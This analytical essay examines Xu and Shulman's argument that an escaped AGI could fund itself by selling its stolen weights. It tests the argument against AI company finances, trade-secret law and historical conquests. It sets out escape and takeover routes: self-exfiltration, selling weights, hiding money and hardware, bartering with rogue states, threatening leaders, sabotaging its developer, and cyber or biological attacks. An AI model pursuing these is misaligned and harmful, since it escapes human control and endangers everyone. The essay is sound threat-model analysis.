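# "Rogue AGI embodies valuable intellectual property": Xu and Shulman's argument about the resources of an escaped AI

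## The argument and its arithmetic

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. A rogue AGI acts outside its developer's control and against the developer's wishes. Many accounts of how a rogue AGI could cause large-scale harm begin with it escaping by copying itself onto computers that its developer does not run. These accounts tend to be vague about money. An escaped AGI has no data centres or bank account, and it may have to compete with the company that built it.

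Xu and Shulman (2021) argue in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* that the AGI would still start out rich, because it would contain some of the world's most valuable intellectual property and could sell it. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, wrote the post from interviews with Carl Shulman, who has written on the economics of advanced AI, and published it on the forum LessWrong on 3 June 2021. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for the post, which does not represent its views. The post is a short argument with one worked example and no data, so checking it mostly means checking the logic and the arithmetic.

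A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Exfiltration is copying the weights out of the developer's systems without permission, whether a person or the model does it. The alignment tax is the extra cost or loss of performance from making an AI do what its developer intends. Slow takeoff is a path to AGI gradual enough for investors and governments to anticipate its value. In *AMA*, an online question session held about a month before the post came out, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called takeoff fast if the world economy starts a one-year doubling before it has finished a four-year doubling.

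### The story that needed repair

Xu and Shulman begin with a story they call naive. A company, Alpha, spends a trillion dollars to create an AGI called Alice. Alice uploads a copy of itself to the internet. The alignment tax applies to Alpha's AI but not to the escaped Alice, so Alice grows faster, outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world.

Alpha would start with between 100 and 1,000,000 times Alice's resources, so even if Alice's resources grew faster, Alice would need a long time to catch up unless the alignment tax were enormous. Xu and Shulman give the example of an employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund who goes rogue with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of what the fund has. Even if unethical business practices gave the employee "a 2x higher yearly growth rate", catching up would take 13 years.

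The 13 is the base-2 logarithm of 10,000, rounded down from 13.3. This is the number of times a sum has to double to become 10,000 times as large, so the calculation assumes that the employee's capital doubles *relative to the fund's* every year. If the fund doesn't grow, the employee must double their money every year. If the fund grows by 50% a year, the employee must triple theirs, which few people would describe as growing twice as fast.

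A commenter, Hoagy, took the phrase in its ordinary sense. With the fund earning 5% a year and the employee 10%, Hoagy divided the logarithm of 10,000 by the logarithm of 1.05 and got 189 years. This is slightly too low, because the employee gains on the fund by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year, or about 4.8%. The exact calculation gives 198 years. For other starting gaps, the years needed to draw level are as follows:

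| Starting gap | Capital doubles relative to the fund's each year | 10% growth against the fund's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 49 |
| 100 times | 7 | 99 |
| 10,000 times | 13 | 198 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 297 |

The correction strengthens the analogy's point. If catching up takes two centuries instead of 13 years, the naive story is even less plausible than Xu and Shulman thought. Even their 13-year figure requires a very large alignment tax. If Alice started with a ten-thousandth of Alpha's resources and doubled its own resources every year, it would catch up in 13 years only if the tax wiped out all of Alpha's growth.

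Hoagy also pointed out that a fund can grow by taking in other people's money as well as by compounding its returns, and that these inflows can make it grow much faster than doubling every year. Hoagy's example was the asset manager BlackRock. By Hoagy's account, the big passive funds took in trillions of dollars with a small price advantage and no strategic advantage.

This is close to Xu and Shulman's own correction. They say that counting only the employee's cash misses most of what the employee has. A hedge fund's value comes largely from its ability to outperform the market, which depends partly on its trading strategies. An employee who knows those strategies could sell them to another fund (or start one, as a commenter added), and so may leave with closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. At 10%, the gap is tenfold and closes in a little over three years on the post's growth assumption,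 or in about 49 years on Hoagy's.

So the choice of what to count at the start matters more here than a lot of extra growth later. But the 10% is a guess. Xu and Shulman cite no case of an employee who left with a tenth of a firm's value, and a trading strategy usually earns less once two funds use it.

### From the employee to the weights

Alpha's expected revenue depends on Alice's weights, the hardware that runs them and the infrastructure that delivers the service to customers, among other things. Alice cannot take the hardware, but it does take the weights, because the weights are what Alice is. This gives it an advantage over the employee, who may know only some of the strategies and remember those imperfectly. Xu and Shulman compare Alice's place in Alpha to that of Google search in Alphabet. The AGI's embodied intellectual property is the commercial value it takes with the weights.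 The model market here means the profits to be made from models about as capable as the rogue AGI.

With those terms, the argument runs:

1. A rogue AGI has access to the intellectual property in its own weights.
2. That property is worth a moderate fraction of the model market.
3. If investors realise that most economic output will eventually come from AGI, as they would in a slow takeoff, the model market will amount to a moderate fraction of the world's wealth.
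4. Therefore a rogue AGI embodies property worth a non-trivial fraction of the world's wealth, and may have influence to match.

The two "moderate" fractions multiply, so the reasoning is valid if both are large enough. If each is a quarter, the product is about 6%, which would still be a very large fortune, but if each is a tenth, it is only 1%. Xu and Shulman put no number on either fraction in the general argument, but they work through one sale.

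### The sale to Beta

Alpha has a monopoly on models powered by Alice, and a competitor, Beta, wants to enter the market. The naive price for the weights is a trillion dollars, because Alpha spent that much to produce them. Xu and Shulman adjust this price for the effects of Beta's entry. Price competition would reduce the two companies' combined profits. Beta may also struggle to win customers who are used to Alpha, distrust a rogue AGI or worry about the law on pirated property. But Beta might enlarge the market. It could be based in a country that export controls had cut off from Alpha's technology, or own robots, chip factories or a workforce able to supervise AI.

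They settle on three assumptions. A monopoly on the technology is worth 1 to 3 times what Alice cost to train; competition halves the available profits; and Beta expects to win 10% to 50% of the market. Multiplied through, these give:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training Alice | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Value of a monopoly | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Total profits once Beta competes | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
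| Beta's share | $50 billion | $750 billion |

The post's own range is $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. Its lower figure includes the halving and its upper figure leaves it out, since $1.5 trillion is half of the full $3 trillion monopoly. (The halving is itself open to dispute, because two sellers can undercut each other by much more than that.)

The factor-of-two error matters little to an argument about orders of magnitude, but it does affect the claim that Alice might sell its weights for more than they cost to train. Under the stated assumptions, Beta would value the weights at between 5% and 75% of the training cost, and never at more than the full cost. Xu and Shulman give a separate reason for the higher price. Better AI may have driven up the price of computer hardware, so that training a replacement would now cost more than a trillion dollars. That would raise the most Beta could sensibly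 pay instead of training its own model, but Beta would pay that much only if its expected profits also rose.

The same assumptions also imply, though this is not in the post, that Alpha loses more from the sale than Beta gains. Before the sale Alpha holds a monopoly worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion, and afterwards the two companies split half of that value, so the difference is $500 billion to $1.5 trillion. Alpha would therefore have good reason to outbid Beta and pay Alice not to sell, but it could not trust a seller that can always keep another copy.

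### How large the market would be

World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so $750 billion is less than 1% of it, and an even smaller share of the world's accumulated wealth. The worked example makes Alice very rich but falls far short of the general argument's conclusion. Reaching that conclusion requires a model market far bigger than a trillion-dollar training run suggests, and the argument for it depends entirely on the premise about investors.

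Xu and Shulman say that if Alice is powerful enough, the market for models like it is a large part of the world economy. If Alice is less powerful, its value depends on how far investors can overcome frictions and uncertainty to fund enormous training costs in advance. To estimate that value, Xu and Shulman assume that investment is roughly efficient, and they quote Christiano in support.

Suppose someone can now raise $X to train an AGI that could take over the world. Christiano reasons that six months ago, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AGI that would merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. That earlier, smaller investment could also have bought a large military advantage, which the investor could have used to seize what the later project had. On this view, an AGI capable of takeover should not be cheap to build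 while people have barely noticed AI, because somebody would already have paid for the lesser version.

From this Xu and Shulman infer that investors will bid for chips and researchers until a powerful model returns perhaps 3 times its training cost, but not 30 times. If the return were 30 times, rival investors would enter and bid up the price of everything the training needs. In a footnote, they consider the limiting case, where server farms and researchers become so expensive that renting the machines to train a world-conquering model would cost most of the world's wealth. The figure of 3 is a judgement that they don't derive. It matches the top of the range in the sale to Beta, where they also infer the value of the monopoly from the cost of training.

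However, efficiency fixes only the ratio between what a model costs and what it earns, not the size of the market. A world in which a $1 billion model earns $3 billion is as efficient as one in which both figures are ten thousand times higher. For the market's size, the argument depends on a further claim that most economic activity will rapidly come to involve making and using AGI, and that early AGI therefore attracts huge investment. Someone who rejects that claim can accept every other step and conclude only that Alice has taken a valuable product.

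Christiano's point also holds only if half the money could have bought something nearly as good six months earlier. That is plausible where progress depends mostly on computing power, which a company can buy in larger or smaller amounts, but less so where it depends on a few people. The issue came up in the question session, where Christiano gave perhaps a 5% chance that a leading project would keep its technology to itself and still stay in front before AI had sped up the economy. He thought the project would need a very large lead to beat a country that put the technology to broad use. One participant replied that the lead need not be enormous if extra money bought little progress, for example because the best researchers were already well paid and committed to their project's goals. In that case, there might have been no nearly equivalent AGI six months earlier, however much investors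 were willing to pay.

In the same answer, Christiano gave fast takeoff a probability of about 25%. A fast takeoff would leave investors much less time to see AGI coming and bid up its price, so the premise about investors is weakest in that case. He described all these probabilities as unreliable and made up on the spot.

### Worth, price and influence

Xu and Shulman move quickly from what the weights are worth to Beta, to what Alice can sell them for, to how much influence Alice has. The corrected range of $50 billion to $750 billion measures only the first of these, the profit Beta expects to make. That profit is the most Beta would pay, since at that price it would gain nothing from the deal. Alice can make another copy for almost nothing, so it could accept a very low price. The price they agree on would depend on how many other buyers there are and how urgently Alice needs money. If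 they split the gain evenly, Alice gets $25 billion to $375 billion.

Xu and Shulman then take Alice's influence to be proportional to the size of the model market, but money influences events only when its owner can spend it, and the owner of a frozen account can't. Alice would have to receive a very large payment, hide it from a company and probably several governments, and find people willing to do business with Alice. Selling the weights could also create influence that the payment doesn't measure, because a buyer that runs them is running a copy of Alice, and that copy may have aims of its own. Donald Hobson, in the most upvoted comment under the post, doubted that "resources" were the right thing to count.

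## What stolen weights would fetch

### The market and the world's wealth

When Xu and Shulman wrote in 2021, no company whose main business was selling access to general-purpose AI models was publicly traded. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since become the first. It went public on 19 November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, and was worth about $1.75 trillion at that day's close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Two weeks later the shares stood 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), which puts Anthropic at roughly $2.2 trillion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. Its latest, reduced valuation target was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5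 Billion* (2026). Using that target for OpenAI, the two companies together come to about $3.4 trillion.

The consultancy McKinsey puts the world's net worth in 2025 at $620 trillion, counting households, companies and governments. Another consultancy, BCG (2026), estimates nearly $550 trillion. The wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* add up to $518 trillion of personal wealth across 56 markets, which hold over 92% of the world's total. Depending on the estimate, Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth between 0.55% and 0.66% of world wealth. This excludes Google and other developers whose AI business has no separate share price, but even three times the two companies' combined value would be less than 2%. To reach a tenth of the world's wealth on McKinsey's figure, the two companies would have to be worth 18 times as much as they are now.

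Their combined sales are smaller still, at about a tenth of 1% of world output. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, and Forlini notes that it had barely changed in two months. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about OpenAI's stalled growth.

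Most of the market value therefore depends on models that don't exist yet. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's valuation, then $965 billion, required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter rate. Someone who copies today's weights doesn't get the future models that are expected to earn that revenue.

An AI company also has employees, sales channels and computing power besides its weights. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September. Nearly half of its revenue flows through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), and a seller of pirated weights could hardly use those marketplaces. The draft prospectus listed $518 billion of computing power that Anthropic had agreed to buy and largely could not cancel, according to *'We must pay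 Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the commitments in the final filing at roughly $800 billion, and cash on hand at $131 billion. The commitments are debts as much as assets, but a buyer of stolen weights who has no such contracts can't serve customers on anything like the same scale.

Anthropic estimated in the filing that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On sales of about $33 billion in the first nine months, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of those customers might well prefer to buy from a pirate with no usage policies, though nobody knows how many.

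### What one model earns before the next one

Xu and Shulman assumed that a monopoly on a model is worth 1 to 3 times what the model cost to train. The best public check on this is an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*. They published it with the research group Epoch AI in January and raised their figure for the cost of running the models in a March revision. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for single models, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025.

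Revenue over those four months was about $6 billion. Computing power to serve users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion, nearly all of which went to salaries, marketing and administration. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. GPT-5's gross profit was thus about 0.4 times its development cost, well below the post's 1 to 3 times.

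The two ratios don't measure quite the same thing. OpenAI had strong competitors, whereas the post's multiple describes a monopoly. The $5 billion covers all of OpenAI's research in the period, some of which will have helped later models, but it leaves out earlier work that went into GPT-5. The $4 billion also includes free users, who took 40% to 50% of the computing power. A buyer of stolen weights could turn free users away, and without them the gross profit would have been $3.6 billion to $4 billion, or 0.7 to 0.8 of the development cost. (OpenAI finds many of its paying customers among its free ones, so a buyer who did this would also find it harder to grow.)

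Later figures fit the post's range better. In a footnote, Sevilla and colleagues extend the count to the successor, GPT-5.2, and get about $4 billion of gross profit against more than $7 billion of development costs, a ratio of at most 0.57, with the model still in service. Anthropic has done better, with revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of only $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan. Operating results include research spending, so gross profit must have nearly covered research, marketing and administration combined, and it probably covered research alone. That suggests a ratio of about 1 or somewhat more, at the bottom of the post's range. Neither company's results support a ratio of 3.

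How long a model stays valuable matters as much as how much it earns each month. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months of GPT-5's release, and Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure". The turnover has not slowed since. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 had a 5.9% share of spending on models through the API (the interface that developers pay to use), compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same age. OpenAI misjudged GPT-6.2's sales badly enough to end November about 20% below its revenue target. An outside buyer knows less than OpenAI does, and so has to allow for the chance that the stolen model will sell as poorly as GPT-6.2.

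Depreciation also hurts the buyer of a stolen model more than it hurts the developer. OpenAI can sell a model from the day of its release, but the buyer of a stolen copy first has to find hardware, write or adapt the software that runs the model, and attract customers. If this takes two months and the model is state of the art for four, the buyer misses half of the period when the model could earn the most.

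Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, also limit the price. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average, and at the end of 2026 the lag is still a matter of months. A company that wants stolen weights can instead wait and legally download something about as good for free, so the most it should pay is the value of having the capability a few months early. At GPT-5's rate of gross profit, three months would be worth $1.5 billion, but only to a company with all of OpenAI's customers.

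Open-weight models would do less to limit the price of an AGI's weights. Being a few months behind matters little while each generation is only somewhat better than the last, but it could matter a great deal if the leading model does most of the work of building its successor. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The weights would therefore be worth more to a rival laboratory for doing research than as a product. If they shifted even a tenth of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined $3.4 trillion market value to the buyer, the gain would be $340 billion, which is within the range in Xu and Shulman's example. This is the strongest argument for a high price, and it depends on what the weights could help to build, which can't be measured from GPT-5's sales figures.

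### A second seller

In the post's example, Beta's arrival halves the total profit. Ben Pace objected in the comments that two competitors can often cut profits by much more than half, because they can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. He still expected the sale to be worthwhile for the second company. Xu replied that he was unsure what happens in practice when a market goes from one seller to two. In theory, he said, perfect competition should push the price down to the cost of producing one more unit, which is very low for software. He had looked briefly for data and found none, perhaps because he didn't know the right search terms.

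Economic theory allows almost any answer. In Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model, two firms with identical products and equal costs compete on price until profit falls to zero. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's older model, firms choose how much to produce, and if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, two firms together still earn eight ninths of a monopolist's profit. Xu and Shulman's figure of one half lies between the two. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that must build capacity before competing on price can end up with Cournot's result. This resembles the AI business, where companies reserve chips well ahead. The cost of serving one more customer isn't negligible either, since computing costs took up about two thirds of GPT-5's revenue.

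Some of the data Xu lacked is now available. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google, yet PitchBook put its gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. Nolan reports an operating margin of 19% for the same quarter, before the cost of paying staff in shares. So competition between several sellers of comparable models has not eliminated profit. However, Claude and GPT are different products, and some customers prefer one to the other. Alpha and Beta would be selling the same model, which is much closer to Bertrand's case. Another commenter, Pattern, pointed out that a model able to do several kinds of work is in several markets, so Beta might avoid the worst of the price war by selling where Alpha doesn't.

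Keeping the post's discounts, a halving and then a 10% to 50% share for the buyer, gives these values for models that companies have really sold:

| Model and period | Gross profit over four months | Value to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August to December 2025 | $2 billion | $100 million to $500 million |
| The same, without free users | $3.6 billion to $4 billion | $180 million to $1 billion |
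| Claude, at the sales of the third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $500 million to $2.5 billion |

The figure for Claude assumes that the second quarter's 44% gross margin continued. All the rows probably discount too much for competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic made these profits with rivals already in the market. The rows also leave out the weights' usefulness in research and any military value, and they cover only four months, although an old model keeps some customers. The estimate rises fivefold from GPT-5 to Claude, in about a year. Most of the increase comes from sales, which are nearly four times as high, and the rest from the gross margin, which is 44% instead of about a third. If sales kept growing at that pace and the margin stayed at 44%, the weights' value to a buyer would pass $50 billion, the low end of the post's range, in about two to three and a half years.

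### Selling a secret that anyone can copy

Alice can collect some of the buyer's expected profit only by selling something that it doesn't legally own and that both it and the buyer can copy for almost nothing.

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Weights are easier to sell than most secrets because Alice can keep the file while answering Beta's questions. Beta can test Alice's abilities as thoroughly as it likes, although with enough answers it could train an imitation. Exchanging the weights for payment is harder. If Alice sends the weights first, Beta can refuse to pay, and Alice can't sue. If Beta pays first, Alice can send a damaged file.

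James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in 1994 that a seller in this position can still get paid. In their model, an inventor with no property rights shows an invention to one firm. The firm could use it without paying, but then the inventor could tell a competitor, and the firm would lose its monopoly. To prevent this, the firm offers a payment that depends on it remaining the only user, and the inventor can get a sizeable share of the invention's value.

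Alice's threat is weaker than the inventor's, because Alpha already runs the model and Beta was never going to have a monopoly. Alice can only threaten to bring in a third company. In Cournot's model with straight-line demand, a third seller reduces the profit of each of the other two by 44%, so Beta would pay up to 44% of its profit to prevent this. In Bertrand's model, two identical sellers already earn nothing, so Beta would have no profit to protect. Alice's promise not to supply another company is also hard to check. Alice could take Beta's money and sell another copy in a country where Beta would not notice for months, and Beta could sell copies of its own. A sensible buyer would expect both and offer less, or pay in instalments for as long as no other copy appears.

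The law lowers the price further. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue anyone who acquires a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Alpha can't sue a model that copied itself, but it can sue Beta. A court can order Beta to stop using the weights and to pay for Alpha's losses, and if Beta acted wilfully, the court can add a further award of up to twice those damages. In Xu and Shulman's example, Alpha always loses more than Beta gains, so damages for Alpha's loss alone would wipe out Beta's profit. To avoid this, Beta would have to stay hidden, which is difficult for a company with a large share of a large market, or operate where Alpha can't enforce a judgment. There, it may find it harder to get chips and reach the customers who pay most.

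The post's hedge-fund employee has a fairly close real counterpart. In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium Management and two traders who had left Jane Street for Millennium, alleging that the traders had taken a secret trading strategy with them. Hearings revealed that the strategy traded options in India. It had earned about $1 billion in 2023, when Jane Street's net trading revenue was about $10.6 billion. Jane Street said its profits from the strategy fell by about half soon after the traders arrived at Millennium. The defendants denied taking any trade secret, and the parties settled in December 2024 without publishing the terms.

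The figures are surprisingly close to the post's guesses. Xu and Shulman thought an employee might take "closer to 10%" of a fund's wealth, and the strategy brought in nearly a tenth of the firm's revenue. The alleged drop in profit also matches the halving they guessed. But this is one case, chosen because it was large enough to reach the newspapers, and the figure for the drop comes from the plaintiff. The case also doesn't show what the strategy would have sold for. The traders took jobs at Millennium rather than selling a file, so their pay was for their future work as well as for anything they knew. Jane Street found out within weeks and went to court.

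Millennium knew what it was hiring, but Beta would be buying a model that had already deceived or evaded the company that built it, and the model itself would be negotiating the sale. Xu and Shulman mention distrust of a rogue AGI only as a reason Beta might lose customers. Beta has more reason to worry than its customers do, since it would be running the model on its own computers with access to its own business. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on the post that the copy of Alice still at Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine Alpha's plans, and that perhaps no amount of money would make it work fully for Alpha. The same is true of Beta's copy, and Beta has less experience with the model than Alpha does. Beta would have to pay the alignment tax too, so it should deduct that from its offer, and it should refuse the weights even for free if it doubts that it can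 control the model at all.

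## Whether wealth would decide a takeover

### What a fortune could buy

Suppose Alice finds a buyer and ends up with a few hundred billion dollars. Xu and Shulman expect its influence to be proportional to the size of the model market. They don't argue for this step, but there is a reasonable case for it. Money can buy hardware, labour, lawyers and political friends, and its owner can decide later which of these to get. Each sale of the weights also puts copies of Alice to work in the buyer's business, so a bigger market means more copies in more places.

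A company has used commercial wealth to gain rule over a country before. The British East India Company beat the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 with about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000. It had made a deal with one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the battle. Within eight years the company held the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

But the East India Company had its own army. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who ran the oil company Yukos, was the richest man in Russia when armed agents arrested him in October 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and most of Yukos's assets went to a state-owned rival. He couldn't keep his fortune once the government wanted it, even though he had a much better legal claim to it than Alice would have to the price of its stolen weights.

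### Objections to counting resources

Donald Hobson objects to measuring the two sides by their resources. He thinks comparing Alpha's resources with Alice's assumes that each side has a definite quantity of them, can add to them only slowly by reinvesting, and can survive sabotage by someone much poorer, which he calls "blatantly untrue". People can steal assets or use them to benefit someone other than their nominal owner. In Hobson's example, the US military has nuclear weapons and the AI doesn't, but one well-written message gets the commanders to fire them where the AI wants, and the commanders think it was their own idea. Or the winner might be whoever first builds self-replicating nanotechnology, which might take only insight and ordinary lab equipment.

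These examples assume an AI with extraordinary powers of persuasion or invention, which would hardly need money. More ordinary cases also support Hobson. The FBI blamed North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. But if a poor attacker can rob or sabotage a rich owner, Alice also gains less from getting rich, even though Alpha's head start protects it less than Xu and Shulman suppose.

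Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Hobson and listed differences between the two sides that a comparison of resources leaves out. The most important is that Alpha's own copy of Alice may refuse to work for it. He thinks the escaped Alice would then probably win however rich Alpha is, because its advantage in intelligence would be so large. If Alpha can align its copy, the safeguards may slow that copy down, which could make Alpha lose a direct contest. Alpha also has to obey the law, though it may have an easier time getting a government to attack Alice's hardware.

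The two sides also win in different ways. Alice might make Alpha's alignment tax much higher, for instance by "neutralizing key AI safety researchers" or by breaking a widely used kind of encryption. Alice might instead cause a global catastrophe that leaves everyone about equally poor. Such a catastrophe would destroy most of the market that made Alice's weights valuable, so Alice's wealth would have played no part in its victory.

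Kokotajlo's argument about intelligence depends on Alpha having nothing comparable to use against Alice. But Alpha has the same model, and might have older ones that it trusts more. If Alpha's copy works for it even fairly well, the two sides have similar intellects but Alpha has far more hardware, so resources matter a great deal.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, chose the post for the site's curated list although he had often disagreed with people who treat the ownership of material resources as the fundamental unit of analysis. He wrote that the post had helped him understand that way of thinking and see better what "feels off" about it, and that he hoped it would eventually help reduce the disagreement.

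### The conquistadors

In his comment, Kokotajlo cited his earlier essay on how a few people can conquer many as "something like a natural experiment". Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz with small Portuguese fleets between 1510 and 1515, which gave him a hold on Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo argues that luck might explain one such conqueror, but not three from the same small region in the same generation.

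Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons explain the conquistadors' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He guesses that the conquistadors also had more experience of this kind of strategy and diplomacy, and so knew whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking their word. They managed this while fighting each other. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him.

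The comparison with the conquistadors shows that a side's initial share of soldiers or wealth can be a very bad guide to who wins. The conquistadors got most of their riches by conquering, so their wealth was more a result of their power than a cause of it.

The conquistador precedent has several weaknesses as evidence about AI. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, and before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor, whose death set off a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Albuquerque in this way, and that even a tenth of the Aztec or Inca forces would have vastly outnumbered the Spanish. But a state that loses its leaders and chain of command can lose far more than nine tenths of its strength, and Albuquerque captured ports rather than empires.

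The sample also overstates how often conquistadors succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander who had failed to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. The successful expeditions were not really a few men against many either, because the Aztecs' local enemies made up most of the army that overthrew them.

Cortés also brought his advantage with him, in his men's swords and horses. Alice has its advantage only while it is running on a computer, and at first every such computer belongs to somebody else, who could switch it off.

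### How much an AI would need at the start

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, define a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. In a follow-up, they contrast two ways of estimating how much power an AI would need before attempting a takeover. An analogy with economics suggests that it would first have to acquire a substantial fraction of the world's resources, while an analogy with history suggests that it might not have to be much more intelligent than a clever human. They don't settle which analogy is better.

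Whether wealth would decide a takeover probably depends on how fast AI improves. In the fast scenarios that Clarke and Martin describe, AI abilities jump within weeks or months. In the best known of these, a single system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. It starts with almost nothing, so it has to win by ability alone. In the slow scenarios, companies and governments put AI systems in charge of factories, logistics and law enforcement over several years, because anyone who refuses falls behind. By the time things go wrong, those systems already control a large share of the world's resources. In one slow scenario, people lose control so gradually that the loss never becomes irreversible at any single moment.

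Xu and Shulman's case for a high price relies on a slow takeoff, but in a slow takeoff people may hand AI systems so much control that none of them needs to escape and sell anything. In a fast takeoff, an escaped AI would have more use for a fortune, but the market would have had less time to create it. Money from a sale matters most in a middle case, where AI is already very valuable, its developers still control it fairly tightly, and the escaped AI is too weak to take over without help.

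### From money to power

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman how an AI would pay people to work for it, since somebody has to open a bank account in person and the financial system is full of delays and regulations. Shulman mentioned cryptocurrency theft as one source of funds, but he agreed that tens of billions of stolen dollars would not build a military on the scale of a nation's. The money could pay for less conspicuous efforts, such as hiring people over the internet under false pretences, or hiring criminals.

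A sale to Beta might bring in more than that. In the post's example, an even split would give Alice at most $375 billion. But even that would cover less than five months of United States military spending, which is roughly $1 trillion a year.

Alice can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, since a program can hold the keys to a bitcoin wallet. Spending the money is harder, because anyone can follow large transfers on the public ledger, the big exchanges have to verify their customers' identities, and the companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze them.

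Alice also can't legally own what it buys. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, under present law, an AI cannot make an enforceable contract and its owner may seize whatever it earns. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib predicted that if people caught an AI trying to copy itself out, the whole legal system would support turning it off. Alice could work through a front company run by a person, but that person would legally own the assets and could take them, and Alice couldn't sue.

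Hardware is the hardest thing to get quietly. One server with eight high-end chips can run a large open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, so if Alice is not much bigger, a few copies might hide almost anywhere. To do as much work as Alpha's copies, Alice would need thousands of servers. Buildings that hold that many use as much electricity as a town, and the operators know who rents the servers. Shulman told Patel that there are "only so many giant server farms", that people can identify them, and that a government could physically destroy them until the AI has something that works without human help.

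He therefore expected an early takeover attempt to rely on methods that take much knowledge and little equipment, mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons. If he is right, the most dangerous early routes to power also need the least money, which makes the price of the weights a weaker guide to how much danger Alice poses.

### Bartering with a state

Shulman also described a trade that an escaped AI could make without money. The leading AI powers distrust each other, and countries that have fallen behind may give a lot for the most advanced systems. The AI could approach such a country (he named North Korea, Russia and China) and offer technology that would let it catch up. In return, the country would provide workers and materials for robots and server farms that the AI controls. Neither side could fully trust the other, but the AI could start by offering things whose benefits the government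 could check immediately. It could also warn the government that another country might accept the deal if it refused.

This is the 2021 argument with a government as the buyer instead of Beta. The claim is also bolder, since Shulman now called the AI's intellectual property "maybe worth as much as the planet". The estimates of what Beta would pay don't limit what a government would pay, because Beta wants a share of the profits from a product, whereas a government might be trying to avoid defeat in a war. A state can also provide land, electricity and protection from other states' police, the things Alice finds hardest to buy.

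Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to think that helping an AI build robot armies was a good strategy. He could imagine an AI deceiving a government, perhaps by posing as a criminal gang that Amazon wouldn't rent servers to, but he hoped even China or Russia would refuse if an AI made the offer openly.

Shulman replied, "One might hope that," but he thought the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had never elected the officials it was supposed to obey, that it did not object to keeping humanity alive, and that it would treat its partners well afterwards. A government might believe that last promise because it would be easy for the AI to keep. The AI could also threaten the country or its leader personally, and it would be a better negotiator than any human. Shulman saw the conquistadors as a precedent for this kind of alliance. Cortés gave the Aztecs'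 enemies something to rally around, and they did most of the fighting.

The same precedent gives a government a good reason to refuse because, as Shulman noted, the Spanish gradually subjugated their allies too. A government that knows this history would accept only if it thought refusing would be even worse, for example because it expected a rival to use AI to destroy it within a few years.

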